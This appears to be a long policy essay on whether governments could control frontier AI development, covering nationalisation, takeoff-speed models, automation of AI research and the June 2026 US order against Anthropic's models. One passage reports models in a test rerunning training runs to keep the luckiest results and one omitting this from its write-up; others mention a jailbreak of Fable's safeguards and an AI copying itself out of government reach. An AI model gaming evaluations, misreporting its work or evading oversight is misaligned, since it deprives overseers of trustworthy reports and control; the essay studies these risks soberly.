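Nationalisation could cause a company to fall behind even if nobody left. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, predicts that nationalisation would bring reviews, licences and compliance rules that would reduce bottom-up innovation. It notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago.

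### Investors and staff under pressure

Investors have not fled so far. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It therefore roughly tripled in the same quarter that the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recounts talk of trillion-dollar valuations when the two companies filed in June to go public. By November, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

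This is good evidence that a public fight with the government does not by itself cut off a leading laboratory's funding. It is weaker evidence about harsher measures, because the government had not made Anthropic retrain a model or give up board seats, so investors have not yet had to price in the later stages of the scenario.

Staff sometimes resign on principle. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes the uproar in September when an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears about AI safety. But that researcher objected to the danger of the technology, so the resignation doesn't show how many colleagues would leave over orders from the US government.

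The essay may also exaggerate how much depends on a few individuals. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a study of scientific papers from 1900 to 2011, which found that larger teams consistently produced higher-impact work. If AI research is similar, a laboratory could survive the loss of most single researchers. This only partly answers jhallard, who compares laboratories to professional sports teams and thinks that how people work together matters as much as who they are, because several departures at once could still ruin a team.

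### When AI does the research

The essay's most serious weakness, which jhallard admits, is that laboratories are trying to automate the researchers whose independence is supposed to protect the laboratories from coercion. A company with 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce. If 15 executives oversaw mostly automated research instead, the company would become much more like an ordinary defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives.

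Automation has gone furthest in programming. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company was adding to its software. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic gets done. This assumes that the code is as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

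A fuller study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewed internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. In the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

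A laboratory still needs its best people. In an internal survey that Todd cites, only one of 18 researchers thought the model Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. AI also remains weak at open-ended research, where somebody has to decide what is worth trying, and tacit knowledge probably matters most there. For now, losing one of the remaining researchers may even do a laboratory more harm than before, since each of them directs more work. If AI also learned to decide what is worth trying, laboratories would depend less on these researchers, and much of a laboratory's knowledge would be in its models' weights, which a government can seize.

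This is why jhallard thinks that, in the long run, the government may wait until researchers are no longer essential and then take control through the board without wrecking the company. But the LessWrong argument is against waiting. Acting while the laboratory still needs its researchers could ruin it, but by the time AI has replaced them, takeoff may have begun or the technology may have spread. Whether there is a good time to act in between depends on how quickly the last researchers become replaceable.

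### Would scientists work for the state?

Many excellent scientists have worked for governments when they believed in the purpose. *Are you really in a race?* describes how scientists joined the Manhattan Project thinking they were racing an expansionist, totalitarian regime. They were wrong, because Nazi Germany had decided against a comparable project. A similar mistake drove the American build-up of long-range missiles between 1957 and 1962. So a government may be able to recruit scientists who believe there is a race, even if there isn't one.

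Fear of China might have the same effect on AI researchers. *Situational Awareness* expected a core team of a few hundred to move to a secure location, perhaps as early as late 2026. But these researchers would see the government take over their employer, and their reaction might depend on what the government wanted. Someone who would gladly help it stay ahead of China might still refuse to train a model for domestic surveillance.

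*Reflections on making the atomic bomb* describes the scientists as only one of the reasons the Manhattan Project succeeded. A government could perhaps make up for some lost researchers with money and organisation, but Meta's experience suggests that money alone would not be enough.

The wartime record suggests that mass resignations are less certain than the essay implies, at least in an emergency that researchers believe is real. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do in a slow, bad-tempered dispute over contract terms.

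### Controlling only one country

If a government coerces a single company, the lead can pass to a competitor down the road. If it takes control of every laboratory in the country and they all slow down, it still controls the best AI in the world until a foreign developer overtakes them. In early 2026 jhallard put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at about seven months. The claim that coercion defeats itself therefore relies partly on an argument about territory:

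1. A government can enforce its orders only on people, companies and data centres within its reach.
2. Developers in other countries can build frontier AI, or soon will be able to.
3. Strict control at home slows a country's own laboratories, or drives their staff and investors abroad.
4. The government must therefore either hold back or accept control over a shrinking share of the field.

*Soft Nationalization* predicts that the US government will not choose to slow frontier AI without an international agreement that includes rivals such as China. In one of jhallard's possible outcomes, the government presses ahead and researchers decide to work elsewhere. Washington would then be shortening the lead it works hard to protect with export controls on chips.

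The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because a government could take control of its laboratories without delaying them. It could give them more chips and electricity and order them to work faster. The second premise depends on foreign capability, which changes with every new model.

A country with a large enough lead might try to make others stop. A LessWrong reader doubted that this would work, citing research on military threats from 1918 to 2001 which found that nuclear states were generally worse at forcing others to comply than non-nuclear ones. The reply was that nuclear weapons are too destructive to use for conquest, whereas a superintelligent AI might offer subtler means, including persuasion. The nuclear record is a reason not to assume that better technology makes other countries obey, but we can't tell from it what a much more flexible technology would allow.

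### Gradual change instead of a decisive moment

In all of these arguments, as in the case for government control, there is a point at which somebody wins or loses. Kapoor and colleagues reject that picture. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. Even if an AI discovered drugs much faster, for instance, patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials. They criticise both those who think superintelligence would remove such obstacles and those who would leave existing institutions unchanged.

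The position develops *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI could be as important as electricity or the internet and still be a "normal" technology. Tabarrok's comparison of AI with electricity supports a similar view, since a government has no single thing to seize when thousands of industries use the same input.

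Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a government that tried to make half of the important decisions about AI's development would probably fail. They would worry more about a different failure, in which hospitals, courts, employers and public agencies adapt too slowly to manage AI's harms or gain its benefits. So they want governments to put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. On this view, a government could lose control without any company defying it, through years of poor decisions about how people use AI. But it could correct many of those decisions later, which it could not do after losing a race to superintelligence.

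Kapoor and colleagues' examples are strongest for AI's effects on the outside world. A laboratory that uses its own model to improve the next one does not have to wait for a clinical trial, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is a separate reason for caution about predicting faster AI research. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, so both findings could be right.

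### Facts that would settle the disagreement

People who agree about what governments want can still disagree about whether control would fail, because they give different answers to these questions:

- How long is the gap between an AI that alarms officials and one that can do research unaided? Several years might be enough to take control of the large clusters, but a few months would not.
- How much compute does AI research by AI require? If it takes trillions of dollars, governments can decide who gets to try. If it takes a few billion, many companies and states could afford it.
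- How many researchers does a leading laboratory depend on, and would they leave if the state took charge? The supply-chain dispute is a poor test, because the US government never forced Anthropic to train a model against its will.
- When a leading laboratory slows down, how soon do foreign or open-weight developers overtake it?
- Does AI's success at tasks with checkable answers carry over to choosing and carrying out original research? If it does not, human researchers keep their bargaining power and governments have longer to act.

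## Whether takeoff could outrun a government's response

AI could improve very quickly and still leave a government time to take charge of it. What matters is whether an order takes effect before the AI project is able to resist. A government therefore acts in time only if:

response time < warning time + time from the start of takeoff until the project could resist

Warning time already reflects how soon officials notice the takeoff, so response time here covers only deciding what to do and enforcing it.

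A project could resist the government if, for example, its AI were so good at hacking or persuasion that officials were afraid to confront the company, or if the AI had copied itself onto computers that nobody in government could find. Nobody knows how far into a takeoff this would become possible. The table below assumes, in the government's favour, that the project cannot resist until takeoff is over. It shows how much warning officials would need if an order under existing powers takes five days, a new regulatory framework six months and a statute two years.

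| Takeoff lasts | Order (5 days) | Framework (6 months) | Statute (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | Officials can start up to 2 days late | Nearly 6 months' warning | Nearly 2 years' warning |
| Three months | Up to 12 weeks late | 3 months' warning | 21 months' warning |
| A year | Almost a year late | Up to 6 months late | 1 year's warning |

The response times are rough, but precedents support them. The US Commerce Department can act within days, as it did in June 2026 when, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), it ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two models. Congress takes much longer. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers, introduced in May 2025, had still not become law when the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reviewed pending legislation in August 2026. A shock can speed Congress up, but Congress still took about a year after Hiroshima to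 pass the Atomic Energy Act.

An order under existing powers would be quick enough in every row, provided officials spotted a one-week takeoff within two days. Officials could start on a framework six months into a year-long takeoff and still finish in time, but for a three-month takeoff they would have to start three months before it began. If the project could resist from halfway through takeoff, the government would need a day and a half of warning before a one-week takeoff to use an order, and four and a half months before a three-month takeoff to use a framework.

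A government could also respond in stages. If it ordered a company to stop its research runs and the company obeyed within five days, the takeoff would stop too, and officials could set up more permanent controls during the freeze. An order that only restricted who could use a model would not stop the takeoff, because the company could keep improving the model internally.

Faster AI research would not by itself make officials decide faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by compressing the last century's technological and political history into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote that if the administration had had only 24 hours to decide, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. AI advisers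 could help officials read evidence and draft orders faster, but people would still need time to consider the advice, and legislatures would still keep to their timetables.

### Why takeoff could be fast

Takeoff could be fast because AI that does AI research improves its own ability to do that research. If a laboratory doubles software efficiency (the useful work AI does with a given amount of compute), the same chips can do twice as much research. But the easy improvements come first, so each further doubling takes more research than the last.

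Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of compute is fixed. Then:

1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
2. Research goes twice as fast as it did before, because the software is twice as efficient.
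3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time, and if it is below 1, they get longer. Here is how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, would take if the first took one month:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings | Next five | All ten |
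|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 3.3 months | 1.0 month | 4.4 months |
| 1 | Same length | 5 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 9.9 months | 43.6 months | 53.5 months |

At r = 1.5, officials who waited for five doublings before acting would have used up three quarters of their time. At r = 0.7, they would still have more than three and a half years left. So waiting for clearer evidence does the most harm when a government has the least time to begin with.

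At r = 1.5, the model implies infinitely many doublings in less than five months, which is impossible, so progress would have to hit some limit first. Nobody knows how many doublings lie between AI that automates research and AI that far exceeds human ability, so the figure of ten is only an illustration.

The assumption that the first doubling takes a month matters as much as r does. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality by about two thirds each year, so efficiency doubles roughly every seven and a half months. For the first doubling to take one month, AI would already have to be making research between seven and eight times faster. If takeoff instead began with a doubling time of seven and a half months, ten doublings at r = 1.5 would take nearly three years.

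### Estimates of r

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In April 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. In its takeoff model, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 2. The group later called its estimate of r crude. It had worked backwards from a guess about how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next.

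The model that AI Futures Project released in December 2025 is less aggressive. It focuses on research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. In its median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. But in 38% of simulations the doublings got shorter, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. (The conversions to r are approximate, because these models count doublings in how much AI speeds research up, not doublings in software efficiency.)

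The group built the newer estimate from three quantities:

- how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one
- how quickly AI's research taste improves
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

Most of the change came from the second of these, which the group estimated from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Davidson and Houlden's earlier model instead relied mainly on how much more efficiently AI has matched its own past performance over time. Both methods extrapolate from research that people did, because AI has not yet done all of the research itself.

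Estimates of r are a shaky basis for policy. Progress slows down if r is 0.8 and keeps accelerating if r is 2, and the same forecasters have moved from one figure to the other within a year.

### Experiments need compute

The usual objection to the feedback model is that researchers also need to run experiments. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting. Step 2 above would then be wrong, because doubling the software's efficiency would not double the speed of research.

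If each doubling sped research up by only 41%, then at r = 1.5 each would take 12% longer than the last, instead of 21% less time. Ten doublings would take about 18 months instead of 4.4. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2. A fairly ordinary bottleneck can therefore turn a fast takeoff into a slow one even if r stays the same.

Some research steps also have to happen in order. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated it. Unless a laboratory finds a faster way to train, it needs at least a month to test what a month of training does to a model, however many researchers it has.

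Anthropic describes another bottleneck using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole process only ten times faster. At Anthropic, models began to write code faster than people could review it, so the company now also has Claude read every proposed change.

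There are good replies to the objection. More efficient software lets many experiments run on less compute, and a laboratory with almost unlimited labour could favour research that needs few experiments. AI could also help design and make chips, so compute would not stay fixed. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures forecasters, thinks this might make a substantial difference within a year, although hardware takes longer to improve than software.

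If compute turns out to be the main limit, the government has more time to respond, because takeoff is slower and officials can slow it further by restricting chips.

### How much AI research AI can already do

AI does best at research when somebody else sets the goal. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so this doesn't mean that a real training run could go 52 times faster.

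Anthropic also had AI agents work on the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

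Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model from the previous November scored 51%. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

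In a stricter test in October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) examined whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-made one they had never seen. In the human-made method, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye, who work at the research group Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

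On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved its gain by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, although their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns.

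Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training but still fell short of it, which suggests that carrying out a good idea is a bottleneck as well as having one. The misleading write-ups are another obstacle to a fast takeoff, because people have to spend time checking work they cannot trust. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and models from a year earlier would have done much worse.

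OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. Its agents complete 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks to do with running trained models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The Decoder reported that one of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training from a fairly vague prompt. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put none of the models in that family at the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

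Partial automation may already be speeding up progress. In August IFP found mixed evidence. Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes acceleration more likely, at least on well-defined tasks. That rate is still far short of the seven- or eightfold increase needed for the first doubling to take one month.

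Anthropic's essay describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, perhaps for lack of energy or chips. AI might do most of the research while people still set the direction, which Anthropic thinks is the outcome the evidence points to. Or AI might design its own successors without human help, at a pace that depends only on compute and on how quickly it finds more efficient methods. Anthropic has an interest in sounding close to a breakthrough, but its caveats are specific, and it published the unflattering result about its researchers' better decisions in a footnote to the essay.

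### When takeoff might begin, and how long it might last

The AI Futures Project forecasters begin with a milestone they call the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026 the project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected.

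In August AI Futures Project added a simpler forecasting method, based on how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI already makes coding 2 times as fast, that an Automated Coder would make it 20 times as fast, and that the gain (the multiple minus 1) doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. Methods based on revenue and on the length of tasks that AI can complete produced similar dates.

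The starting figure for the speed-up is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated it at about 4 times on average in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.2, the same calculation would give May 2029. The date shifts by only a year because the method assumes such rapid growth after the starting point.

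An Automated Coder would not start a takeoff on its own, since it might still choose poor experiments. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance that it would do so within three years. The August update made very fast takeoffs less likely because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better software. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of simulations, to allow for unforeseen steps that cannot happen in parallel.

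Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect a faster takeoff than their model predicts. Lifland's main reason is that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo has also written that he trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, because so few people have studied the subject.

These forecasts suggest that a one-week takeoff is very unlikely, even according to people known for predicting rapid change, but that a takeoff lasting several months is a serious possibility. They assume that companies go as fast as they technically can and that no government slows them down, so they are a reasonable guide to what officials would face if they did nothing.

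These forecasts would be a poor guide to the exact date. The group's December model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, and the April update then moved the date about a year and a half earlier. An official who planned around either forecast would have had to revise the plan within months.

### Companies have already given a warning

OpenAI has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company met an earlier target, an automated "research intern", in September 2026. Under human direction, the intern can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028, according to an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

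As of December 2026, those dates are 15 months to two years away. If officials believed them and began work now, they would have time to build a new framework before even a one-week takeoff, though a statute that took two years would not be ready until the later date.

A government's warning time depends on what officials believe as well as on what they can find out. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh judged that only a handful of people in the three branches of the US government understood what was happening as of 2025. More people have since tried to tell them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to his post published by AI Futures Project.

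Companies' targets are weak evidence by themselves. A company raising money has reason to overpromise, and officials who had acted on every past prediction of human-level AI would have acted far too early. Officials need measurements that would look different if a takeoff were approaching.

### Proposals for earlier warning

IFP's August report expects that any acceleration could come quickly and with little warning, and much of it concerns what the government should know beforehand. It asks companies to publish, among other things:

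- how well their internal models do on long and messy tasks, and how far ahead they are of the public ones
- how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed and how much to those that people designed
- how often people review or correct AI's work on each type of task
- how the number of human researchers is changing
- how quickly the company makes discoveries and improves its models

Trends in compute and human review would probably give the most warning, because they should start to change well before people drop out of the process. Spending on agents might also give warning. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day. If that figure rose tenfold in a quarter while people reviewed less and less of the output, it would be a clear warning.

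IFP wants the law to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks, but not to publish most of these figures. Companies would then have to reveal fewer commercial secrets, but a company could stop publishing its figures just when they became alarming. Existing state laws require nothing specific to automated research.

Two bills before Congress would give the government some information about the models companies use internally. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models, including any that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

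That second trigger might come too late to give officials advance notice, because takeoff may have begun by the time a model can automate research. The word "unprompted" also leaves a loophole, because a company could argue that its model sped up research only when told to. Requiring companies to report gradual changes in compute and human review would be more useful, though harder to write into law.

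The government also needs people who can understand the reports. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI. Some of its staff would work inside AI companies, and it would have a direct line to a senior official. Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress on AGI, lasting perhaps two years, with cleared members, expert staff and the power to subpoena company leaders. It would inform a few legislators early, since Congress as a whole moves slowly. Hiring is a problem for both plans because AI experts can earn far more in the private sector.

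Other proposals would speed up the government's response instead. IFP wants the government and companies to agree in advance on thresholds for automated research that would trigger a specific action, such as moving compute and staff from AI research to safety work or to serving customers. Marsh wants a register of advanced chips and a tested method of converting data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. A conversion order might take weeks to carry out if inspectors had already practised it, but years if they first had to invent the equipment and train a few thousand installers.

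A government could also slow takeoff. One idea in the interview with Kokotajlo is to require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. In the feedback model, halving a project's research compute makes every doubling take twice as long, so a three-month takeoff becomes a six-month one. The rule would have to be in force before takeoff began, and officials would need a way to tell whether a data centre's compute was being used for research or to serve customers.

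## What the US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models little more than a day after officials heard that one of them had a weakness. This is the best real test so far of how fast a government can act against a leading AI company and whether the company obeys. It is weaker evidence on whether a government could control AGI, because officials only stopped people from using a product, while Anthropic kept the weights and continued its own research.

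### From Mythos to the directive

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown software vulnerabilities and chain them into working attacks. Because of this, the company offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this arrangement went wrong. Glasswing began with 12 partners and soon took in about 40 more. The administration then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms firm, of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released its next model.

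Meanwhile the White House was working on a general policy. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, raised concerns. On 2 June Trump signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a company could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

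Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The rest happened within two days (times are Eastern):

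- Thursday 11 June: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.
- Friday morning: officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. (A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had no warning before the government's ultimatum.)
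- Friday, 1 pm: the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.
- Friday, 5:21 pm: a directive arrived from the Commerce Department, forbidding Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model.
- Friday, about 10 pm: Anthropic had shut both models off for everyone.

Talks in Washington had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

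| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the Mythos announcement to an executive order | Up to two months |
| From Amazon's warning to the directive | About a day |
| From the directive to the shutdown | Under five hours |
| From the directive to partial approval | 14 days |
| From the directive to the end of the controls | 18 days |
| From the executive order to a finished framework | About two months |

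Both the order and the framework came faster than the earlier illustrations assumed. The five days allowed there for an order under existing powers now seem like more than officials would need. If they can decide on an order and enforce it within a day and a half, they could start five and a half days into a one-week takeoff and still finish in time, provided the project could not resist before the end.

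But officials had known since April roughly what Mythos could do, and the NSA had already argued for export controls, so they had made part of the decision before Jassy called. The warning also depended heavily on luck. Amazon had reported the jailbreak to Anthropic, and the government might have heard much later if Jassy hadn't already had a call scheduled. The episode is good evidence that officials can decide and enforce quickly, but it gives little reason to think they would notice a takeoff, especially inside a company with no outside customers to test the model.

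### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

The directive did not ban the models outright. It required Anthropic to get the government's approval before making them available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. In principle, Americans at home could have carried on using both. In practice they couldn't, for the following reasons:

1. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
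2. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.
3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.
4. The order took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build one.
5. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by shutting off access for everybody.

The government used a power that reaches only foreigners, but it got a complete shutdown because Anthropic did not know enough about its customers' nationalities to cut off only the foreign ones. The same power might not work so well again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey the same directive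 and keep serving Americans, so officials would need a different law to take the model off the domestic market.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Anthropic obeyed but thought the order was a mistake. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases, because no company knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

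In Anthropic's tests, published later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

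Officials described the order as a last resort. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon's earlier dispute with the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had paused access while it looked into the problem. An official also said that the government had left other models alone because they had not reached the level that Mythos set.

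The evidence about the jailbreak itself favours Anthropic, but the government's worry went beyond what Amazon had found. Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, then sold the same underlying model behind a filter that it expected someone to eventually get through completely. Amazon got through part of it within two days. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

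Anthropic's obedience is more striking because it disagreed so strongly. It had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but it complied with a formal order in under five hours. This counts against the idea that a friendly visit from two officials would be enough to make a company comply, since the government had to use the law with Anthropic.

### Licensing without a licence

OpenAI restricted a release at the government's request, without being ordered to. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, it launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but the government had asked it to wait. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. The delay lasted 12 days, well under the 30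 that the executive order suggests for voluntary review, although the framework for those reviews did not yet exist.

The administration reportedly finished that framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who may see it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

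Adam Conner had already argued that these events add up to a licensing system, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created it, but the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic. One person familiar with the June directive told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in June that the voluntary scheme could become something companies felt they had to follow. It also noted that an intelligence agency would decide which models the scheme covered, using criteria that developers might not be able to see.

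Anthropic's promises after the dispute support Conner's reading. The company offered government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them and substantial compute for their research. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which suggests that companies do need permission.

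The companies also had strong commercial reasons to give way. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was racing OpenAI to go public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will. A company that earns money by selling access to AI is easy to threaten in this way, but one that expected to build AGI within months might care much less about a few weeks' lost sales.

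Even a strict licensing system would cover only the release of models and access to them, not training or internal use. The US government probably controlled when these models reached the public, but not how Anthropic or OpenAI developed them.

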